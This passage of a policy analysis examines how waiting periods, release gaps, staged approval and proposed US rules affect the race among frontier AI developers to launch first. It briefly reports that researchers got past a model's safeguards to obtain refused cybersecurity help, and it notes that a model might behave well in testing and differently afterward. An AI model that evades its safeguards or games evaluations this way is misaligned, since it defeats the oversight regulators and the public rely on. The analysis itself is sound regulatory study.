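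A regulator could instead start the window when the first developer files, and give the same approval date to everyone who files within the next three months. No fixed date could then separate two developers who finish a month apart. But this is close to the FCC's old system, in which the first application set the deadline for everyone else. A rival's filing might likewise force an AI developer to rush at a time it could not have planned for.

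A regulator would have to adjust the window as leads change, whichever method it chose. GPT-4 held first place on one set of benchmarks for roughly a year. If its nearest rival had been a full year behind, even a yearly deadline would always have put the two in different windows.

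## Waiting periods before release and minimum gaps between releases

The effect of a waiting period on a race depends mainly on which event starts the period. Suppose it starts at filing and lasts 30 days. If Company A files on March 1 and Company B on March 15, they launch on March 31 and April 14. Company A is still two weeks ahead, so the companies now race to file first.

### Whether a delay lowers quality

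Qi argues that a mandatory delay makes products worse. In the model, a firm files when it considers its product finished, leaves it unchanged during a review, and launches when the wait ends. Qi concludes that each firm would file earlier by the full length of the wait, and so would launch a less developed product on the same date as without the rule. Any delay would therefore leave society worse off than no rule.

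This does not follow from the model's own equations. If r is the discount rate, a firm that files at time a and waits for a time D earns:

payoff = exp(−r(a + D)) × product value at time a × market share

The rule changes the payoffs only by multiplying them by exp(−rD), the discount for receiving them later. This shrinks the payoffs from going first and going second by the same proportion, so it can't change which is larger. Each firm therefore files when it would otherwise have launched. Quality stays the same, and the launch is delayed by the length of the wait.

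The paper's appendix nearly reaches the correct conclusion. It divides both payoffs by the common factor and recovers the original equation, with the filing date in place of the launch date. But it then states that firms file earlier by the length of the wait, which contradicts that equation.

In the earlier example, the first firm launches at time 0.38 if there is no rule. Qi considers a wait of half that, or 0.19, which is about ten weeks if one unit of time is a year. A firm that filed at 0.19, as the paper predicts, would earn about 0.12. It would earn 0.21 if it let its rival go first and filed at 2.40, so it has no reason to file at 0.19.

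| Case, with a wait of 0.19 | First firm files | First firm launches | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Frozen model, as Qi concludes | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Frozen model, from the equation | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Changes allowed after filing | 0.19 or earlier | 0.38 | 0.32 |

A weaker version of the claim can still hold. Filing first might bring its own reward, such as attention from investors. A wait would delay income from customers but not that reward, so filing early would become more attractive. The effect would be small unless developers are very impatient, because a wait of 0.19 lowers the value of later income by only about 2% in the example.

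Qi predicts that models released under mandatory delays will be measurably worse than comparable models released without them, and suggests China as a real case. Since August 2023, generative AI services there have had to pass a filing and security assessment before launch. Under the corrected model, the Chinese rule would delay AI models without making them worse. Nobody seems to have made the comparison, and it would be hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of China's more limited access to advanced chips.

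### When developers can keep working after filing

Qi also discusses another drawback of freezing a model. When progress is uncertain, a firm may learn something useful during the wait but be unable to act on it. For example, a developer might discover on day 10 of a 30-day review that its model sometimes deceives users. A strict freeze would force it to either leave the fault in place or withdraw the model and start again.

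Letting developers change their models solves this problem but can make the rule pointless. A firm that planned to launch at 0.38 can file an unfinished version at 0.19, keep working, and launch at 0.38 as before. Qi says a delay without a freeze would lead to later launches of better models, but that assumes firms would finish their products before filing. They have no reason to wait if filing early has no drawback.

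A wait longer than 0.38 would have an effect, because even a firm that filed on the first day of development could not launch until the wait ended. The rule would then set a minimum development time. In practice, though, AI developers are always starting new models and could file a plan for each one long before they needed it. When filing early was cheap, satellite companies filed for systems they were not ready to build.

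A regulator could compromise by starting the waiting period only once a working model exists, then allowing repairs to safeguards but no new abilities. Reviewers would have to retest whatever changed and would need a way to tell a repair from an upgrade.

A waiting period does not make the product safer by itself, whether or not the model is frozen during it. If the model is frozen, the extra time does not improve it, and if it isn't, there may be no extra time. Any gain has to come during the review, when reviewers may find a danger and be able to act on it, or people outside the company may prepare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposed a voluntary testing period partly to allow such preparation. Under the proposal, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could pay to help governments and companies take precautions before a model with new hacking abilities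 reached the public.

### How a review can change what developers file

If reviewers can block a launch, a developer has a reason to fix faults before filing. The strength of this incentive depends on how long the review takes as well as how good the tests are.

Suppose reviews take 30 days and start as soon as a model arrives. The developer in the earlier example, which would have to file two weeks late to repair a fault, loses 14 days if it repairs first. If it files the faulty model and the reviewers find the fault, it can finish the repair during the first review but must go through a second, so it loses 30 days. A developer that cares only about delay will repair first if it thinks the chance of detection is above 14/30, or 47%. With a six-month review, the threshold was 8%.

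A short review therefore delays careful developers less, but it also deters careless ones less, because getting caught delays them by only another month. The regulator could make up for this with better tests or a longer wait for developers that knew about a fault and hid it. If reviewers can only give advice, as in the CAISI proposal described earlier, getting caught causes no delay.

### Two months of follow-up for COVID-19 vaccines

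A waiting period can also start when evidence begins to accumulate. In October 2020 the FDA told makers of COVID-19 vaccines that before it would authorize emergency use, it expected a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose in their large trials. This meant following at least half of the participants for two months or more. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks, so the FDA expected to see the common ones within two months.

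A company had to recruit and vaccinate tens of thousands of people to start this waiting period, rather than just file a form. Companies still had a reason to hurry, because the first to do this could apply first. Pfizer announced its first results on effectiveness on November 9, applied on November 20 once it had enough follow-up, and received authorization on December 11. Moderna received authorization a week later. The rule shifted the race to recruiting volunteers, where haste did less harm than it would have in judging side effects.

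The wait did real harm, since COVID-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day while Pfizer was completing its follow-up. But a standard set in advance protected the reviewers from pressure. The guidance made authorization before the November election very unlikely, and the White House at first resisted it.

Two months of follow-up in a vaccine trial can miss very rare side effects. The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021 after a trial with about 44,000 participants, roughly half of whom got the vaccine. In April, US health agencies paused its use after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the vaccinated participants was about 0.02. Another six months of follow-up would almost certainly not have found the problem, because the trial had too few participants.

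Time probably limits the testing of AI models less than the testing of vaccines. A vaccine's side effects take weeks to develop, whereas testers can run many copies of a model at once and send it millions of requests in a few days. Studies with people are the exception, such as the laboratory trials that Anthropic found too slow to keep up with new models. Most other tests depend more on the number of testers and their computing power than on how much time passes. A waiting period for AI would therefore make more sense if it started when reviewers had full working access to a model, rather than when the developer submitted a form.

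### Executive Order 14409

An early draft of Executive Order 14409, the US order on early government access to frontier models, would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, President Trump decided not to sign a version with a 90-day access period. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he did not want the government to slow down innovation. He signed a version with a 30-day period on June 2, 2026.

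Under the final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can choose to let the government use a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before it reaches the public. This is less like a waiting period than many summaries suggest. The order does not say whether the developer must freeze the model.

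It also directly covers only cyber dangers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that deceived its users or could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on those grounds alone.

### A withdrawal and a limited release

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1,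 19 days after the shutdown.

The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

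OpenAI limited its next launch, releasing GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limit and that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The government approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

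The argument that a delay leaves the race unchanged holds only if every developer waits equally long. In June and July, each company's wait depended on a separate negotiation. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Then, for about a week after July 1, customers could buy Fable 5 while OpenAI's newest model was still limited to its small group. When waits are negotiated separately, a developer has less to gain from finishing a week early, because the government's decision could easily outweigh that lead, and more to gain from good relations with officials.

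The threat influenced behavior. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the limited release hoping to avoid what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress, which rarely share political allies, concluded that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice.

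It is much less clear whether these delays made either model safer. Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so the intervention did change the product. But if Anthropic was right that the demonstrated abilities were already available elsewhere, it is hard to judge how much risk the change removed. Anthropic already had an agreement with the Commerce Department for testing before deployment, yet Amazon's researchers found the weakness soon after launch, which suggests that a review needs skilled outside attackers. The government published no findings on GPT-5.6.

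### Secret criteria and an undefined clock

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models around August 1 but still had not published it more than two months later (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of its Astra model "productive", but outsiders can't check the results.

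Keeping the exact tests secret is useful, since developers that know them can tune their models to pass. But a review encourages developers to fix faults before filing only if they know the general criteria for what counts as a fault. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

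Secrecy also favors companies that have seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that a hidden review can't reassure the public, because outsiders can't tell whether a model passed on its merits.

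De Mooy argues that the GPT-5.6 case left three things undefined: when the waiting period starts, when the government can extend it, and what happens when it ends. De Mooy would set a maximum length and let the developer release the model by default when the period ends. To restrict release for longer, the government would have to name its legal authority and give written reasons.

A default of release would protect developers from an endless review, but it also means that a model can reach the public because the reviewers were short of staff or the developer was slow to answer their questions. It turns the waiting period into a deadline for the regulator, and there is evidence from drug regulation on the effects of such deadlines.

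### Drugs approved just before the regulator's deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has committed to deciding most applications within set times. The original targets were 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and their makers were also more likely to have to add the FDA's strongest safety warning. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data.

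Later work supports the general finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines had cut short the final stage of discussion. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) studied drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline.

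None of these studies proves that the deadlines caused all of the difference. Drugs with ambiguous evidence may take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous, which would produce the same pattern. But the bunching shows that deadlines change when reviewers decide, and the hurry probably affects some of their decisions too.

The risk could be larger for AI. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can turn an application down or ask for more data, and the drug stays off the market. If an AI model launches automatically when the review period ends, an unfinished review has the same result as a favorable one. Rules could reduce the problem by pausing the deadline while the regulator waits for the developer's answers, or by allowing the regulator one extension of fixed length if it gives its reasons.

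### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal version of the 30-day review. He described an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modeled on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

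The voluntary first stage would work mainly through reviewers' feedback, which a developer in a hurry could ignore or avoid by not taking part. In the second stage, failing would mean losing access to the US market, so developers would have a reason to prepare. Both stages would still reward speed, because the first model to pass would launch first.

Hassabis expects the body to update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually to write its own tests, which developers could not see in advance. A quarterly schedule fits the pace of AI better than a yearly one. METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so each set of tests would be in use for a little less than one doubling.

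The body would also use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, so a developer that wanted to skip the wait could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis thinks developers would want frontier status for its prestige. That is plausible for companies that sell their models as the best available, but less plausible for companies that compete on price.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would skip the voluntary stage and wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. The benefits of blocking would come sooner, but the agency would have to rely on untried tests. Hassabis also wants the standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks become serious enough.

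### A gap that grows with each release

The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes that developers coordinate a slowdown themselves by each observing a minimum gap between their own frontier launches. The gap would start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each launch until it reached an agreed limit, such as 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would use the time for outside testing and safety reports. Small updates and patches would not count as launches.

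The post compares gradually lengthening the gaps between releases with nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits and gradual reductions more readily than an immediate halt. Each developer gives up only a little at each step, and all of them can shorten the gaps again if someone breaks the agreement. Outsiders can check compliance easily because launch dates are public, although they would still have to agree on which launches count.

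The effect would be small at first. According to the post, new frontier models appear every four to six weeks, so gaps of two and four weeks would delay almost nobody. The sixth gap would be 12 weeks. Reaching 24 weeks would take 12 launches and about three years, by which time AI might be radically different. If the agreement instead added two weeks to each developer's usual schedule, which the post also seems to suggest, it would delay launches immediately.

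A minimum gap between releases can give a company a reason to improve its model before launching, which an ordinary waiting period doesn't. Suppose the gap is 12 weeks. Company A launches a half-finished model on January 1, and Company B launches a better one on January 15. A can't release a new model until March 26, so it has the weaker product for ten weeks. If customers move to the better model, as they often do on OpenRouter, A would have done better to work on its model longer before launching. If customers stay with whoever came first, the gap gives A no reason to wait.

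A minimum gap also gives developers a small incentive to rush, because launching one model sooner lets them launch the next one sooner. The incentive would be large if the gap applied to the whole industry, so that one company's launch blocked everyone else's. The first developer to launch would then have the newest model on the market for the full 12 weeks. A minimum gap should therefore apply to each developer separately.

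Longer gaps mean larger jumps between models. If developers kept improving their models internally at the pace METR measured, the length of task a model can complete would grow by about 20% in four weeks, 70% in 12 weeks and 190% in 24 weeks. Tests designed for the previous model would be less reliable after a large jump. Developers would be tempted to present major upgrades as minor ones to avoid the wait, but a strict definition of an update could delay an urgent safety fix.

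According to the post, Chinese developers might join because they are already three to six months behind, so a few weeks' delay would matter little to them, and because slower American launches would help them catch up. The second reason is doubtful, since the rule lets the leaders keep improving models they have not launched and would delay others' chance to learn from those models.

### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

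Developers that agreed among themselves on a minimum gap between releases could face antitrust claims, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they offer customers. The post argues that using the gap for safety tests would distinguish the agreement from "cartel-like suppression of model launches".

US courts may not accept that answer. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court held that companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress can make an exception. An agreement about timing can also delay safety improvements as well as risky products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large US carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and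 they settled the case.

A court or regulator could not tell from profits which kind of agreement it was, because in the two-firm example waiting together raises profits by two-thirds and also gives customers better products. It would do better to ask whether the delay lasted longer than the tests required, whether outsiders could see the results, and whether the companies had also discussed prices.

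On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

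The subscribers will probably need more than public statements to win. Similar statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches in November 2026 also suggest that the companies had not agreed to stop releasing models.

The legal risk is much smaller if the government imposes the interval, because a developer that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. A supervised standards body might also be legally safe. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep fixed commission rates because Congress had given a federal agency the power to supervise them. Hassabis's standards body would probably need similar authority from Congress to coordinate a slowdown, and an executive order could not grant that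 authority.

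## Staged approval

Staged approval lets a developer add users or uses step by step, as the evidence allows. It is a form of approval regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define in *An FDA for AI?* as regulation in which the regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on. New drugs go through similar stages, from small trials for basic toxicity to trials of safety and effectiveness in patients.

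Under staged approval, each stage ends when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a set date as a waiting period does. A developer with weak evidence therefore waits longer than one with strong evidence, which gives both a reason to prepare well. However, neither can be sure when it will launch.

Companies also release models gradually by choice, but they can end these gradual releases whenever they like, for instance on the day a rival launches.

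### Two developers and a 5% cap

Suppose Company A finishes a model on January 1, and Company B finishes an equally good one on March 1. The market has 1 million customers. At most 100,000 of them can adopt a new model in any month, and each customer stays with the model they pick. When both models are on open sale, new customers split evenly.

Without a rule, A signs up 200,000 customers before B arrives. The two split the other 800,000 evenly, so A ends up with 600,000 and B with 400,000.

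Suppose a regulator limits each model to 5% of the market, or 50,000 customers, for its first four months. On March 1, A has only 50,000 customers instead of 200,000, so it can't take the market before B launches. But A's cap ends on May 1, and B's doesn't end until July 1. In those two months, only A can sell without a cap, and it signs up 200,000 customers. The final count is again 600,000 to 400,000. Like a waiting period of the same length, the cap delays A's reward without reducing it.

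The table compares this with three other versions of the rule.

| Rule | A's customers | B's customers | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 5% cap for four months, then open sale | 600,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| The same, but A fails its review and needs three more months | 450,000 | 550,000 | −100,000 |
| Each model may add at most 5% of the market per month | 550,000 | 450,000 | 100,000 |
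| 5% cap, then open sale for both on the same day | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |

In the third row, the stage depends on evidence. A's model has a fault that takes three months to repair, so B reaches open sale a month before A. If A had found the fault in January and repaired it before starting the first stage, it would have started on April 1 and still reached open sale on August 1. Starting with the fault therefore saved A no time, whereas without the rule it would have given A three extra months of sales. Evidence-based stages still reward speed, but only if the model passes. How much safety work they produce depends on how well the review finds faults.

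The fourth row limits growth, so A's advantage is its lead multiplied by the monthly limit. With a two-month lead and a limit of 50,000 customers a month, that is 100,000 customers. A limit of 2% a month would cut the advantage to 40,000, but serving the whole market would take 26 months instead of 11. Most customers wouldn't get to use a model until after its successor appeared.

The last row combines stages with a common deadline, and it is the only version that removes the advantage completely.

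A simple cap can even make the race worse. Suppose 100,000 customers a month start looking for a model, and those who can't get one wait and take the first that goes on open sale. On May 1, A would gain 300,000 waiting customers at once, and would finish with 750,000 to B's 250,000. Some customers would presumably wait for B, but a developer that expected a queue would have more reason to hurry than without the rule.

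The cap also fails if a few customers account for a large share of spending. If the largest 5% of customers spend half the money in the market, A could sign them all in its first stage and have half the revenue before B arrives. A regulator could prevent this by limiting revenue instead of the number of users, or by helping to choose the first users.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) supports limits on growth for a different reason. In its model, a company learns privately about a technology's effects, partly by using it more widely and partly by letting time pass. The regulator does not know how the company learns. A limit on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted over time, gives the regulator the best worst-case result. It is also the only policy with that result that the regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

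### Why developers might skip stages

In one extension of his model, Qi lets firms choose how widely to release a product, from a research paper with no users to full deployment. A narrow release does less harm and reveals something about the risk, so starting narrow has value. Qi concludes that a larger first-mover advantage leads to fewer and shorter stages.

The argument for this is only a sketch. It measures the cost of starting with few users by the sales the firm gives up. A firm that starts with 5% of users gives up 95% of its share of the product's value, or 0.67 of that value if its share is 0.7 and 0.52 if its share is 0.55. But by the same formula, a firm with no rivals would give up 0.95 and have the strongest reason to skip stages. The formula alone therefore does not show that competition shortens them.

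The conclusion is still plausible, because a firm with rivals may permanently lose the customers it turns away, while a firm with no rivals can sell to them later. A compulsory stage reduces that risk, because B can't take more than its own cap allows if A turns a customer away.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask why a developer would test too little even without a rival. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer releases the product to everyone or to a limited group. Up to some number, having more users makes it more likely that everyone learns how harmful the product is. In the second period, the developer can release the product widely or withdraw it. The harm falls mostly on other people, and the developer is more optimistic about it than the rest of society.

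Making the developer pay for all the harm may not stop it from launching too widely if it thinks the product is less likely to be dangerous than the regulator does. Suppose users pay 100 for the product in each period, and a dangerous product does 300 of harm in each period that it is widely used. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance. The developer expects to earn 100 in the first period and pay 60 in damages, so it launches to everyone. The regulator expects 150 of harm, which is more than the product is worth. A small test could have revealed the danger before the second period with almost no harm, but the developer skips it because it doesn't expect much damage from a full launch.

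The regulator could instead charge the developer a tax of 150 in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop the full launch, but an optimistic developer expects its product to pass, so it would overvalue testing and run the test on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to raise the tax for optimists, and developers would then pretend to be pessimists.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the quantities directly. It first decides whether the product can go to everyone or only to a test group, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators already run similar schemes, called sandboxes. More than 50 have adopted them since Britain's did in 2015.

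The model has only one developer, so it can't show whether stages reduce the reward for speed in a race. It judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, which could be wrong. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is not true of an open-weight AI model that people have already downloaded. The result has also changed. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) found that neither approval nor liability was enough by itself, and recommended combining compulsory testing with liability. That combination may be safer in practice, because liability gives the developer a reason to be careful about dangers the test missed.

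### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a limited group under a program called Project Glasswing. The group included cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a modified version of the model, to the public. No rule required the restricted stage, which lasted about two months.

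Guerreiro and colleagues treat Glasswing as an example of the testing in their model. They write that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reports that OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.5-Cyber model. So competition does not always push developers to skip stages, though it may have helped that two leading rivals were both restricting their cyber models.

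But Glasswing was also meant to give defenders a head start. In the first month, Mozilla used Mythos to fix more than ten times as many Firefox flaws as an earlier Claude model had found. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These results are stronger evidence about the state of the world's software than about whether Mythos was safe to release.

The two purposes call for different endings. A stage meant for learning should end when the developer and regulator understand the model's risks. A head start should end when defenders have fixed what they can, or when attackers have something as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time:

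chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute for the model, and τ is the length of the head start. Suppose defenders need three months on average and attackers need six. A two-month head start works 42% of the time, and a six-month one 63%. If attackers need only one month, the chances are 23% and 25%, so the extra four months add almost nothing. The best length falls toward zero as attackers get faster.

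In their own model of such head starts, Landolt and colleagues find that a developer would commit to a limited delay only if the cost of holding back its AI model falls within a certain range.

A stage restricted to trusted users is also a weak test of safeguards. Glasswing's partners did not want to commit crimes with Mythos, so their use could not show how well safeguards would hold up against people who did. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release. Before open sale, a regulator would need either a stage with ordinary users or a team paid to behave like attackers.

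Trusted partners can also be valuable customers, so a developer that reaches large technology companies first may gain much of the reward for launching first while serving very few users. Nothing published on Glasswing shows whether Anthropic gained this way, but a cap on user numbers would not have prevented it.

### Who would test, and who could stop a launch

*Certified Safe* (2024) is an early plan for approving AI models, covering only the largest projects. A developer would need the regulator's permission twice, first to begin a large training run and then to deploy the model, and monitoring would continue afterward. The plan names five difficulties:

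- developers might deploy models without permission;
- the regulator has to decide what a model must show before deployment;
- experiments on models have to be reliable;
- safe models should be able to skip the process;
- the process should not create too much paperwork.

The training gate goes beyond launch timing, since it limits what a company can build.

Later US proposals have mostly been weaker. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As described there, the bill would not require models to meet a particular standard.

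OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, the proposal mentioned earlier, would require CAISI to evaluate models but would not let it block them. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this leaves only disclosure and liability to put pressure on a developer that disagrees with the findings, and neither can undo a catastrophe. The blueprint would introduce the evaluation requirement only after CAISI had enough staff and expertise.

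Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its own *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage.

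The framework sets out several options for blocking models. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court first.

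In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. No other agency could halt a model on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. These limits would apparently prevent another sudden order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

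Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. Under that bill, government-licensed private auditors would also report imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that neither this nor an earlier House draft requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. Sexton wants a compulsory review that a model must pass. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and decisions to block or release would be temporary and reversible where possible. CAISI or licensed private auditors could run the review.

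| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Developers that refuse testing can't deploy | Program starts within 90 days of the law |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | Launch allowed if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer and independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Risk reports every six months |
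| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | A federal judge | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Secretary of Commerce | Auditors report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed auditors | Whoever runs the review | Before every frontier launch, with no set length |

The effect on a race depends mostly on what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under Sexton's plan, the model stays off the market. Under Anthropic's two proposals and the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has done its paperwork can launch, and the model stays available until someone stops it. These last three are closer to safety standards with an emergency power to withdraw a model. They would do little to reduce the reward for speed, because Company A could still launch two months before Company B.

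Anthropic's framework does include one useful incentive. A developer barred from deploying further models could fall behind in the next generation, which may hurt it far more than a fine would. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same effect in medicine, where even a profitable company has to keep the regulator's trust because its future income depends on drugs still awaiting approval.

Sexton's plan would delay launches, but the first developer to pass would still launch first. It would also need far more testers. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the testing itself instead of building a new industry of auditors that the developers pay. That would avoid one conflict of interest but leave more power with the White House,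 which Sexton also worries about.

### What makes AI different from a drug

Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI largely lacks the conditions that help the FDA work. A drug is a fixed molecule, so a regulator can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took the same thing. But developers and customers keep modifying AI models, by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and each change can alter the risk. A regulator has to decide which changes create a new product, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

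The possible harms are also better known in medicine than in AI. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage. AI testers may not have imagined the worst outcome, and a model might behave well during tests and differently afterward.

A third problem is that a developer could still use a model internally, or someone could steal it, after regulators refuse permission to sell it, whereas a rejected drug usually goes unused. Regulators may also fail to notice models built by small groups or in other countries.

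These arguments apply differently to staged approval. A first stage with real users can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, which helps with the second problem. But it makes the first worse, because developers usually improve a model while people are using it. If 50,000 people try a model in February and a changed version goes on open sale in May, some of the evidence is out of date. As with a waiting period, the regulator has to choose between freezing the model and retesting the changes.

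Staging has an advantage over a single approval followed by further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. Companies have little reason to finish such studies once they have full access to the market, but they would have a strong reason if 95% of their customers were still waiting for the results.

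Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of AI approval. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first. They also say approval may work better in an industry with a few large companies, which roughly describes frontier AI now.

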